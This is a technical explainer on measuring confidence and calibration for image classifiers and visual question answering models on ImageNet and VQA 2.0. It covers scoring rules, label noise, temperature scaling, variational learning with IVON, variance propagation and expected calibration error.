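# Measuring uncertainty in image classification and visual question answering: calibration and accuracy on ImageNet and VQA 2.0

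## The two benchmarks and what a confidence score says

Image classification assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories. Visual question answering (VQA) adds a written question about the photograph, such as "What color is the sofa?", and requires a short answer. A neural network gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, which should show how likely the answer is to be right. The score matters most to people who cannot check the answer themselves. In *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) give the example of users with visual impairments, who may act on whatever the system tells them.

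A model's confidence is harder to judge than its answer because no data set includes the true probability that the model is right about a particular photograph. Researchers instead compare confidences with outcomes over thousands of examples. The resulting score depends on which answers were right and how confident the model was in each. Most techniques for estimating uncertainty change both, so a better score may reflect better answers, better confidences or a mixture. Researchers have tested many of these techniques on two large public data sets, ImageNet and VQA 2.0.

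### One label per photograph, ten answers per question

In this literature, "ImageNet" nearly always means a subset of a larger collection. The full collection held 14,197,122 images in August 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). It groups them by the noun concepts in WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. The organizers of a yearly competition that began in 2010 picked 1,000 of these concepts so that none is a broader version of another. They collected photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and crowd workers checked them. Each photograph has exactly one official label. The training set has about 1.2 million images, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the validation set has 50,000. Because the organizers hide the test labels, papers usually report results on the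 validation images. The standard measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's most probable class is the official label.

VQA has no fixed list of categories. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) took photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO collection and asked crowd workers to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" but not a person. Ten other workers then answered each question in a few words. Many of the answers could be guessed without the picture. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that in this first version of the dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%.

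Goyal and colleagues built VQA 2.0 to make it harder for a model to answer correctly from the question alone. For each question, photograph and answer, they showed a worker 24 similar photographs and asked for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen photograph. A model that ignores the picture gives both photographs the same answer, so it should get at least one wrong. The pairing is incomplete because workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, and in about 9% of cases the new majority answer matched the old one. A model that read only the question scored 48.2% when trained and tested on the old data, and 43.0% when trained and tested on the new. Some of a model's confidence on VQA 2.0 may still come from the wording of the question.

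VQA 2.0 has 204,721 photographs and 1,105,904 questions, according to the VQA project, which maintains it. About 443,000 of the questions are for training, 214,000 for validation and 453,000 for testing.

### How VQA accuracy works

With ten human answers per question, the benchmark needs a rule for partial agreement. Agrawal and colleagues divide the number of humans who gave the model's answer by three and cap the result at 1:

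accuracy = min(matching humans / 3, 1)

On this formula alone, three matches would earn full marks. The official score adds a step. As VQA's *Results Format Overview* explains, the evaluation code applies the formula to every possible set of nine annotators out of the ten and averages the results, which keeps machine scores consistent with human ones. (A human's answer has only the other nine to match.)

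There are ten such sets, each leaving out one annotator. If m of the ten annotators gave the model's answer, then m of the sets leave out a matching annotator and contain m − 1 matches, while the other 10 − m sets contain all m matches.

| Matching annotators (m) | Sets with m − 1 matches | Sets with m matches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 set scoring 0 | 9 sets scoring 1/3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 sets scoring 1/3 | 8 sets scoring 2/3 | 0.6 |
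| 3 | 3 sets scoring 2/3 | 7 sets scoring 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 4 sets scoring 1 | 6 sets scoring 1 | 1 |

Beyond four matches the score stays at 1.

If five annotators called the sofa "white", three "tan", one "off-white" and one "beige", the answer "white" would score 1, "tan" would score 0.9, and "off-white" or "beige" would score 0.3. "Cream" would score 0, even if it seemed reasonable. Before matching, the code lowercases the text, drops articles and most punctuation, and turns number words into digits, but it does not count synonyms as matches.

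### From logits to a confidence

A classifier's last layer gives every class a raw score, called a logit. The usual way to turn K logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities is the softmax:

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to 1. With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the model predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.87. Doubling all three logits raises the confidence to 0.98 without changing the predicted class. Two networks can therefore predict the same label for every image in ImageNet with very different confidence scores.

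VQA models mostly take the same approach. ViLT and BEiT-3, two networks that process images and text together, treat the task as a choice among 3,129 answers. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues, 2025) describes this as standard practice. A short list can cover most answers because people answer briefly. In the first version of the data, 89% of answers were a single word, and Agrawal and colleagues found that the 1,000 most frequent answers covered 82.67% of all answers in training and validation. However, the model can never produce an answer that is missing from the list.

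A softmax suits a task with one right class. It fits the sofa badly, since the four human answers there earn 1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, which add up to 2.5. Many VQA models therefore train with a separate sigmoid for each answer:

probability of answer k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

Each sigmoid depends only on its own logit, so "white" and "tan" can both get high scores. Whitehead and colleagues tested four VQA models, all trained this way with the graded accuracies as targets. At test time, however, they computed confidence by passing the logits through a softmax.

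Softmax and sigmoid always give the highest confidence to the same answer within one question, the one with the highest logit, but they can rank answers to different questions differently. Suppose a model with only three possible answers gives one question logits of 2, 2 and −3, because two synonyms both fit, and another question logits of 1, −3 and −3. The highest softmax confidences are 0.50 and 0.96, while the highest sigmoid confidences are 0.88 and 0.73, in the opposite order. Whitehead and colleagues point to this splitting of confidence between synonyms as one reason a model may decline a question it had answered correctly.

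### When is the model "right"?

On ImageNet an answer either matches the label or doesn't, so a confidence of 0.6 means that about 60% of the answers given at that confidence should be right. VQA 2.0 grades its scores, so the natural equivalent is that answers given at 0.6 should score 0.6 on average. Very different sets of answers can meet this condition. Ten answers that each matched two annotators average 0.6, and so do six answers that score 1 mixed with four that score 0. Some questions also have a maximum score below 1. If ten annotators gave ten different answers, no reply can score more than 0.3, and a model that reported 0.9 would be overconfident even if it had picked the best answer available.

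Papers score VQA answers differently, and one paper may use two conventions. Whitehead and colleagues measure error as one minus the graded accuracy. For expected calibration error, which compares confidence with accuracy in groups of answers, they count only the most frequent human answer as correct. The answer "tan" for the sofa therefore has an error of 0.1 but counts as wrong when they measure calibration.

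In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) used trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch, and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. One photograph labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. A snake labeled as a Saharan horned viper is a sidewinder, which they confirmed by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A third of the images contain objects from several of the 1,000 classes, and 3.8% contain objects from none of them.

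Estimates of how many ImageNet labels are wrong depend on who checks them. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports 11.1%, excluding images that its annotators were unsure about. An earlier relabeling, ReaL, gives 15.7%, and the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports an estimate of about 20%.

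If 11% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that names a valid class in every photograph containing one, always with confidence 1, can score at most 89% and will look overconfident by at least 11 points. Real classifiers may escape part of this penalty because they learned from labels made by the same process. Volkov and colleagues rescored a range of models on the images that do contain a valid class. The accuracy of EVA-02, a strong classifier trained on ImageNet labels, rose from 91.33% to 91.38%, while that of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose from 72.54% to 77.64%. Part of any such rise comes from more lenient scoring, which accepts any valid class when an image contains several. But if a model's accuracy rises by five points while its confidences stay fixed, the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy also shifts by five points, so cleaner labels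 could change how models rank on calibration.

Wrong labels are also concentrated among the images that matter most for measuring uncertainty. Guo ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet over the validation set and found 1,892 images for which none of them gave the official label. Among those on which the new annotators reached a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Guo then ranked all the images by the average probability that the classifiers gave the official label and took the same share from the bottom, and 58% of those were mislabeled. So when the benchmark counts a confident prediction as wrong, the error is sometimes in the label.

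The main problem with VQA labels is that annotators disagree, which doesn't necessarily mean any of them is wrong. Agrawal and colleagues counted an average of 2.70 different answers per question. People scored 95.77% against one another on yes/no questions but 72.67% on questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number, partly because the scoring rule treats "happy" and "joyful" as different answers. Guo found that in VQA 2.0, fewer than half of the ten annotators gave the official answer to 41,201 of the 214,354 validation questions (19%).

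The scores are still useful. Whitehead and colleagues checked by hand the zero-scoring answers that their most cautious models gave instead of abstaining. About 93% were correctly scored. Most of the rest meant the same as a human answer, differed from one only in being singular or plural, or were acceptable but missing from the human list. Correcting for them changed the scores slightly but not the ranking of the methods. This supports using the scores to compare methods on one model, but it gives less reason to take a 1% error rate literally.

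### Ambiguous inputs and limited training

A confidence of 0.5 can have two different causes. The photograph may be blurred, or it may show both a desk and a keyboard when the label can name only one. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data of the same kind will not remove it. Alternatively, the photograph may be clear but unlike anything in the training set, so many settings of the network's weights that fit the training data equally well give different predictions for it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data should reduce.

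A single confidence score doesn't show whether different versions of a network agree. Suppose a method draws ten versions from a distribution over the network's weights. The average probability for "desk" is 0.5 if all ten versions give it 0.5, but also if five give it 0.99 and five give it 0.01. These cases differ only in the spread of the predictions, so Wieczorek and colleagues record the variance as well as the mean.

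Random draws alone do not guarantee a measure of epistemic uncertainty, however. In *Contextual Dropout*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also average over versions of a network, made by randomly rescaling or switching off some of its units. They describe the resulting uncertainty as purely aleatoric. The randomness in their method is separate for each input, and its influence does not fade as the training set grows. To capture epistemic uncertainty as well, they would have to put a probability distribution on the weights.

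Neither benchmark tests the distinction cleanly. Disagreement among the ten VQA annotators is a rough sign of ambiguity, but synonyms and careless answers also cause it. ImageNet's single label hides ambiguity entirely, because the search query that found the picture usually determines which of several visible objects is labeled, according to Volkov and colleagues.

### Why studies divide the validation set

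All of these measurements require the human answers to each question. According to the VQA (2017) challenge organizers, the training and validation annotations are public. The test answers are not, and the challenge server returns accuracy figures, which don't measure calibration. Researchers therefore make their own test sets from the 214,354 public validation questions.

Whitehead and colleagues split their VQA 2.0 questions into three sets that share no photographs. They used 86,138 questions to tune the VQA models and train the selectors, the functions that score whether a model should answer or decline. They used another 21,878 to check the selectors and kept 106,338 only for the final evaluation. Each photograph has several questions, so a selector trained on one of them would have an unfair advantage on the rest if they appeared in another set. Wieczorek and colleagues follow the same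 procedure.

Accuracies on this split differ from those on the public leaderboard. CLIP-ViL, the strongest model Whitehead and colleagues tested, scores 74.17% on the official test set and 70.01% on their held-out questions.

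## How uncertainty estimates are produced, and which methods change the answers

Some methods adjust the confidences of a trained network, while others train the network differently or run it many times. The main difference for comparing scores is whether a method can also change the predicted answer. If it can't, accuracy stays fixed, and any change in a calibration score comes from the confidences.

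Temperature scaling and a selector trained on top of a frozen network do not change any answers. A selector that subtracts the spread of several sampled predictions from their mean also keeps the answer that the samples gave on average. Vector scaling changes a few answers. Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, variational learning and variance propagation can change any of them. The methods also differ in how much computation they need, which researchers mostly measure in forward passes (runs of an input through the network).

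### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, proposed a correction with a single parameter. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

probability of class k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. The logits of 5, 3 and 1 that gave a confidence of 0.87 earlier give 0.67 at T = 2. As T grows, the probability of every class approaches 1/K. The method is deterministic and needs only one forward pass.

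To choose T, researchers run the network on labeled images held out from training and store the logits. They then pick the T with the lowest negative log-likelihood, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. For ImageNet, Guo and colleagues chose T on 25,000 of the 50,000 validation images and tested on the other 25,000.

The best temperature T is easy to find. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the loss is a convex function of 1/T, with a single lowest point as long as the network gets at least one held-out image wrong. If it gets them all right, which can happen by chance when the held-out set is small, the loss keeps falling as T shrinks, and the fit pushes every confidence toward 1. One of their remedies is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never make the network more confident.

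Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number, which keeps them in order, so the predicted class stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro proved that, among corrections that multiply the list of logits by a matrix and add a constant to each, only those equivalent to temperature scaling preserve the top class for every possible set of logits. A more flexible method that keeps all the answers must therefore be nonlinear.

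Temperature scaling can change which images a network is most confident about. Whitehead and colleagues left it out of their experiments on the grounds that it does not alter the ranking of examples. That is true for sigmoids, where the confidence depends on one logit, and for a softmax over two classes, but not always for a softmax over three or more. For example, if one image has logits of 1, 0 and −10 and another has 2, 0 and 0, their confidences are 0.73 and 0.79 at a temperature of 1, but 0.62 and 0.58 at a temperature of 2. The second image's confidence falls further because the higher temperature shifts probability to two other classes, while the first image has only one other class with more than a negligible probability.

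Temperature scaling seems to have only a small effect on how many real images a classifier can answer within a fixed error limit. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, applied it to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet. The share of images the model could answer with at most 0.5% errors rose from 7.1% to 10.2%, but the share at 1% errors fell slightly, from 23.7% to 23.5%.

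### Vector scaling

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, so the logit z_k becomes w_k z_k + b_k. Researchers fit these parameters on held-out data, as they would a single temperature, but vector scaling has 2,000 parameters for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 6,258 for a list of 3,129 VQA answers.

Multiplying each class's logit by its own number can reorder the classes. Suppose "white" has a logit of 2.0 and "tan" has 1.8. If the multipliers are 0.8 for "white" and 1 for "tan", with no offsets, the new logits are 1.6 and 1.8, and the answer changes from "white" to "tan".

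In practice, vector scaling hardly changes the answers. Guo and colleagues found that the fitted multipliers were nearly equal, which makes vector scaling almost the same as temperature scaling. Wieczorek and colleagues applied vector scaling to three VQA models, each with four ways of producing confidences. Accuracy rose in some of the twelve cases and fell in others, by at most 0.10 percentage points. A few more answers may have changed than these shifts suggest, because gains and losses cancel out in overall accuracy. But with shifts this small, better answers can explain little of any improvement in the calibration score.

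Guo and colleagues also tried a full matrix, in which every new logit depends on all the old ones. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the matrix has about a million parameters, and the fit did not converge.

### Selectors trained on a frozen network

Rescaling uses only the logits, which may leave out useful evidence. Whitehead and colleagues instead train a small second network, called the Selector, to predict how good the VQA model's answer is. The Selector receives the VQA model's internal representations of the image, the question, and the two combined, along with the model's answer probabilities. Two answers with the same softmax confidence can therefore get different scores if, say, one question asks for a count and the other for a color.

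The Selector is trained to predict the graded VQA accuracy of the model's answer. For the sofa, the target is 1 if the model answered "white" and 0.9 if it answered "tan". Whitehead and colleagues chose this over a right-or-wrong target so that the score would reflect partial credit. At test time, the method needs one forward pass through the VQA model and one through the much smaller Selector.

Because the VQA model stays frozen, adding the Selector cannot change its accuracy, which provides a useful check on published comparisons. Wieczorek and colleagues list an accuracy of 73.60% for a BEiT-3 base model and 74.26% for the same type of model with a Selector. The two results must therefore be based on different sets of answers, and some of the Selector's advantage in this comparison may come from a more accurate underlying model.

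### Averaging over several networks

Bayesian methods work with the posterior, a probability distribution over a network's weights given the training data. The ideal prediction averages over all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability. Nobody can compute that average for a large network, so researchers draw M sets of weights, θ_1 to θ_M, from an approximate posterior and average the results:

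p(y | x) ≈ (1/M) × [f(x; θ_1) + f(x; θ_2) + … + f(x; θ_M)]

Here x is the input and f(x; θ_m) is the list of class probabilities from the network with weights θ_m. The averaging happens after the softmax or sigmoid. The answer is the class with the highest average probability. M draws need M forward passes.

Monte Carlo dropout gets its draws from dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step to discourage overfitting. Dropout is normally turned off at test time, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so repeated passes over one photograph give different probabilities, which the method then averages. Wieczorek and colleagues used 64 passes. Their BEiT-3 models use a variant called drop path, which skips whole branches of the network instead of single units. The method needs no extra training, but the amount of randomness depends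 on the dropout rate, which is usually chosen for accuracy. Contextual dropout makes that randomness depend on the input.

A deep ensemble consists of several separately trained networks. They differ because each starts from different random weights and receives the training data in a different order. At test time, each network makes one deterministic prediction, and the ensemble averages them. An ensemble of five therefore needs five full training runs and five forward passes. Ensembles often improve the answers. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim et al., 2024) reports that on CIFAR-10, a data set of small images in ten classes, a single network scored 91.86% and an ensemble of five scored 93.57%.

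### Variational learning and the IVON optimizer

Ordinary training looks for one set of weights with a low average loss. Variational learning looks for a whole distribution q over weights, by minimizing

λ × (average loss over weights drawn from q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The first term favors distributions whose typical draws fit the data well. Alone, it would shrink q to a single point with the lowest loss. The second term keeps some spread in q. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from p, a prior distribution chosen before training. The factor λ sets the balance between the two terms and usually equals the number of training examples. A smaller λ gives a wider distribution.

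For large networks, q is nearly always a normal distribution in which each weight has its own mean m and variance v and varies independently of the others. A ResNet-50 with 25.6 million weights therefore has about 51 million means and variances to learn. Early methods learned them by ordinary gradient descent and did not scale to large networks. This led some researchers to believe that good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates were incompatible.

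Shen and colleagues made the approach practical with an optimizer called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). For each weight, one training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a value θ from the normal distribution with mean m and variance v.
2. Compute the gradient ĝ on a small batch of data, with all weights at their drawn values. The gradient is the slope of the loss as the weight changes.
3. Estimate the curvature of the loss: ĥ = ĝ × (θ − m) / v.
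4. Update a running average ḡ of the gradients and a running estimate h of the curvature: h ← βh + (1 − β)ĥ + (1 − β)²(h − ĥ)² / [2(h + δ)].
5. Update the mean: m ← m − α(ḡ + δm) / (h + δ).
6. Update the variance: v ← 1 / [λ(h + δ)].

The learning rate α sets the step size. The weight decay δ pulls the means toward zero and acts as the prior. The constant β is just below 1, so h changes slowly.

To see why step 3 measures curvature, suppose the loss is (c/2)(θ − a)², a parabola with curvature c. Its gradient at θ is c(θ − a). Multiplying by (θ − m)/v and averaging over many draws of θ gives c, because the average of (θ − m)² is v and the average of θ − m is zero. A single draw can give a negative estimate, and the squared term in step 4 keeps h positive when that happens.

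Where the loss curves sharply, a small change in the weight raises the loss a lot, so h is large and IVON takes small steps and learns a small variance. The variance stays large where the loss is flat, because the data barely constrain the weight there. With the settings that Wieczorek and colleagues used for BEiT-3 on VQA 2.0 (λ = 500,000 and a starting h of 0.5), each weight begins with a standard deviation of only about 0.002.

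The trained network can make predictions in two ways. The mean network ignores the variances and sets every weight to its mean m, so it needs only one forward pass. Sampling usually draws 64 sets of weights from q and averages the resulting predicted probabilities.

Variational learning can therefore change answers both through training and through averaging, and the change in training can matter more. In Shen and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, a ResNet-50 trained with the standard optimizer AdamW reached 75.16% accuracy. The IVON mean network reached 77.30%, and averaging over 64 samples raised this to 77.46%. Averaging therefore gave a net gain of about 80 correct answers on 50,000 images, although more answers may have changed, some becoming right and others wrong.

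### An example in which averaging changes the answer

Suppose a photograph shows a desk with a keyboard on it, and the classes are "desk", "keyboard" and "mouse". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that only the last layer's weights vary, and that the two samples lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the mean. The mean network's logits are then halfway between those of the samples.

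| | Logits (desk, keyboard, mouse) | Probabilities | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 1, 4, 0 | 0.05, 0.94, 0.02 | keyboard |
| Sample 2 | 1, −3, 0 | 0.72, 0.01, 0.27 | desk |
| Average of the two samples | | 0.38, 0.47, 0.14 | keyboard |
| Mean network | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | desk |

The mean network averages the logits and then applies the softmax, while sampling applies the softmax first and then averages the probabilities. The logit for "keyboard" varies between 4 and −3 and averages 0.5, which is lower than the constant 1 for "desk". But a logit of 4 gives "keyboard" a probability near 1, and a logit of −3 can't reduce that probability below 0, so "keyboard" has the higher average probability.

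Averaging changes the answer from "desk" to "keyboard", which corrects an error if the official label is "keyboard" and introduces one if it is "desk". The confidence also changes, from 0.51 for "desk" to 0.47 for "keyboard". A calibration score reflects both changes together.

The two samples disagree strongly, and the average probability of 0.47 hides this. Wieczorek and colleagues designed a selector that takes it into account:

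score = (mean probability of the chosen answer) − (standard deviation of that probability across samples)

The selector doesn't change the answer, which is still the one with the highest mean probability. Subtracting the standard deviation for "keyboard" (0.65) from its mean probability (0.47) gives a score of −0.18. A model that could decline to answer would do so on this photograph before most others. If both samples had given "keyboard" a probability of 0.47, the standard deviation would have been zero and the score 0.47.

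Subtracting the spread generally makes the scores too low, and a negative score isn't a probability. Wieczorek and colleagues therefore use these scores only to decide which questions to answer, and measure calibration with the plain average. They found no systematic benefit from the subtraction with Monte Carlo dropout, and suggest this is because dropout's spread wasn't learned from the data.

### Variance propagation

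Sampling estimates how much the output varies by repeating the forward pass. Variance propagation calculates this variation directly, in one pass. Each unit in the network passes on a mean and a variance instead of a single number (its activation), so every type of layer needs a rule for computing the outgoing mean and variance from the incoming ones.

A linear layer multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the products and adds an offset. For one input x and one weight w that vary independently, the mean of the product is the product of the means. Its variance is

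var(wx) = [var(w) + mean(w)²] × var(x) + var(w) × mean(x)²

The first part of the variance comes from uncertainty in the input, and the second is added by the weight. If w has mean 2 and variance 0.1, and x has mean 3 and variance 0.5, the product has mean 6 and variance 2.05 + 0.9 = 2.95. The layer adds up the means and variances of all its products, plus those of the offset. Adding variances is right only if the products vary independently, which isn't quite true in a real network. But tracking how all the activations vary together would take roughly a thousand to a hundred thousand times more memory in a transformer, the type of network behind ViLT and BEiT-3.

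Normalization layers are harder. Layer normalization takes the D activations in a layer, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the result. Since the activations are uncertain, so is the number it divides by. An earlier method called Streamlining calculated the divisor from the means alone. In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation*, Wieczorek and colleagues replace the squared divisor with its expected value:

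expected s² = s²(means) + (1 − 1/D) × (average variance of the activations)

With the divisor fixed at this value, the layer is linear again. Suppose four activations have means 1, 3, 5 and 7, each with variance 1. The means alone give s² = 5, but its expected value is 5.75. Before the final rescaling, the first activation has a mean of −3/√5.75 = −1.25, compared with −1.34 in the mean network. Subtracting the layer's average reduces its variance from 1 to 0.75, and the division then reduces it to 0.75/5.75 = 0.13.

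Uncertainty therefore changes the mean as well as the variance, which is how the method can change answers. Activation functions, which apply a nonlinear transformation between layers, have a similar effect. The common ReLU function turns negative numbers into 0. For a normally distributed input with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is about 0.40, while the mean network would pass on 0. Under Streamlining's rules, by contrast, the means stay equal to those of the mean network until the output layer.

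At the output, the method draws many sets of logits using the final means and variances, converts each set to probabilities, and averages the probabilities. This adds little computation, since only the last step is repeated.

The errors from assuming independence build up over many layers. Wieczorek and colleagues correct for them by multiplying the variances at key layers by factors fitted on held-out data, and call the full method Calibrated Variance Propagation. This calibration step resembles temperature scaling, but it can change the answer because the scaled variances affect the means in later layers.

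### Training and test costs in 2026

| Method | Extra training | Test cost per input |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | less than a second of fitting | 1 pass |
| Vector scaling | at least 100 times longer to fit than a temperature, with 100 classes | 1 pass |
| Trained selector | one small network | 1 pass, plus the small network |
| Monte Carlo dropout | none | 64 passes in the VQA experiments |
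| Deep ensemble of three | two more full training runs | 3 passes |
| IVON, mean network | 0.8% to 4.2% more time than AdamW on VQA 2.0 | 1 pass |
| IVON, sampling | same as for the mean network | usually 64 passes |
| Calibrated Variance Propagation | IVON training, then a short calibration | 2.2 to 2.9 times one sampled pass |

How much training time IVON adds depends on the network. On VQA 2.0, Wieczorek and colleagues measured an increase of 0.8% for ViLT and 4.2% for the larger BEiT-3, partly because IVON's extra memory use forced them to use smaller batches. Shen and colleagues found no difference for a small image classifier, but two versions of the language model GPT-2 took 19% and 23% longer, which they attributed to the sampling step and unoptimized code. These figures exclude the time spent searching for good settings. IVON is sensitive to the learning rate and the starting value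 of h, but on VQA 2.0 the best results almost always came when the two multiplied to 0.01, which reduces the search to one number.

Variance propagation is more than 20 times faster at test time than drawing 64 samples, but it roughly doubles the memory a forward pass needs. Drawing fewer samples also saves time, but it can make the answers less accurate. With the ImageNet network that Wieczorek and colleagues used to test variance propagation, averaging two samples gave 76.4% accuracy and averaging four gave 76.9%, both below the 77.2% that the mean network reached in a single pass.

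## Calibration error and how it is estimated

A classifier is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies. A network usually gives a probability to every class, so this condition can apply to the chosen class, to each class separately or to all the probabilities together.

Calibration of the top answer requires that, for every confidence p,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

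Calibration of each class requires the same of every class's probability, including those of classes the model did not choose:

P(true class is k | probability of class k = p) = p

Calibration of the whole probability vector requires that, among all images with the same list of probabilities q, each class turns up as often as the list implies:

P(true class is k | list of probabilities = q) = q_k

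A model can pass one test of calibration and fail another. Suppose it answers "desk" for half the photographs and "keyboard" for the rest, always with a confidence of 0.6. If 70% of the "desk" answers and 50% of the "keyboard" answers are right, its top answers are calibrated because its overall accuracy is 60%, but its probability is too low for "desk" and too high for "keyboard". The probability for "desk" can also be right on average but too low when "keyboard" is the main alternative and too high when "mouse" is. The model then passes the test for "desk" as a single class but fails the test for the whole vector of probabilities.

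A system that either answers or declines needs only a reliable confidence in its answer. For that purpose, *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) calls stronger calibration conditions difficult and useless. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) describes a case where those conditions matter. A diagnostic system gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumor, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. The patient needs the 10% to be accurate, even though aggressive cancer isn't the top answer.

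With many classes, the stronger conditions are also hard to test. If 25,000 ImageNet photographs cover the 1,000 classes evenly, each class has only 25. Hardly any two photographs get the same list of 1,000 probabilities, so they can't be grouped by prediction to count how often each class occurs. The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), therefore covers only the top answer.

### Computing ECE by hand

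Even top answers rarely share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins of similar confidence. ECE is the average gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, acc(b) is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers:

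| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 50 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.0040 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.0060 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.0160 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.0300 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.0585, which some papers would write as 5.85%.

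A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, while overconfident bins fall below it and underconfident bins above it. ECE is the average vertical distance to the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, so it discards the direction of the error. In the table, the two lowest bins are underconfident and contribute 0.0065 to ECE, while the other three are overconfident and contribute 0.052. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the underconfident and overconfident parts separately. If a reliability diagram doesn't also show how many answers each bin holds, a gap of 0.05 based on 50 answers looks almost as serious as a gap of 0.06 based on 500.

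*When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of vision-language models that state their own confidence, mainly reports such plots. ECE added little there because it nearly reproduced the ranking by accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.96. In the extreme case where every model claimed 90% confidence in every answer and none was more than 90% accurate, ECE would equal 0.9 minus accuracy and so add no information.

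### Graded answers on VQA 2.0

On VQA 2.0, a bin's accuracy can be the average of its graded scores instead of the share of right answers. Wieczorek and colleagues compute ECE this way, using 15 bins. Suppose a bin holds ten answers with an average confidence of 0.70. Five score 1, and the others score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0. The bin's accuracy is 6.8/10 = 0.68, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.02.

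If only the five answers with full marks match the most frequent human answer, the bin's accuracy under Whitehead and colleagues' rule is 0.50, and the gap is 0.20. The same answers and confidences can look well calibrated under one rule and badly overconfident under the other, so ECE values from the two papers are not directly comparable.

### How wide bins hide errors

Suppose the top bin contains 250 answers with a confidence of 0.85, of which 95% are right, and 250 with a confidence of 0.95, of which 85% are right. Both confidences are off by 0.10. But the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so its gap is zero.

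The cancellation can only lower the score, because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. Merging all five bins in the table gives an average confidence of 0.7275 and an accuracy of 0.682. ECE falls from 0.0585 to 0.0455 because underconfidence in the bottom bins offsets some of the overconfidence in the top bins. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the binned error is never above the true error. They also showed that, for any choice of bins, it is possible to construct data with a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49.

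Kumar and colleagues also tested whether binning underestimates calibration error on ImageNet, using VGG16, an older image classifier with an accuracy of 64.3%. They recalibrated it on 20,000 validation images, used 5,000 more to set the edges of bins with equal numbers of images, and measured the error on the remaining 25,000. With 15 bins, the estimated error was about 0.02. Finer bins raised the estimate, and they concluded that the true error was at least twice the 15-bin estimate. These figures are square roots of average squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, which give large gaps more weight than ECE does, but they found the same pattern with ECE.

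### How small samples add errors

Sampling noise pushes the estimate the other way. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, and every answer in a bin has a confidence of 0.5 and a 50% chance of being right. In a finite sample, slightly more or slightly less than half of the answers will turn out to be right. ECE uses the absolute value of the gap, so these deviations add up across bins instead of canceling. For n answers with a true accuracy of p, the average gap is about

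0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Dividing the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 15 equal bins puts about 3,333 in each. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, sampling noise produces an average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.007 in a bin with 50% accuracy and about 0.003 in a bin with 95% accuracy.

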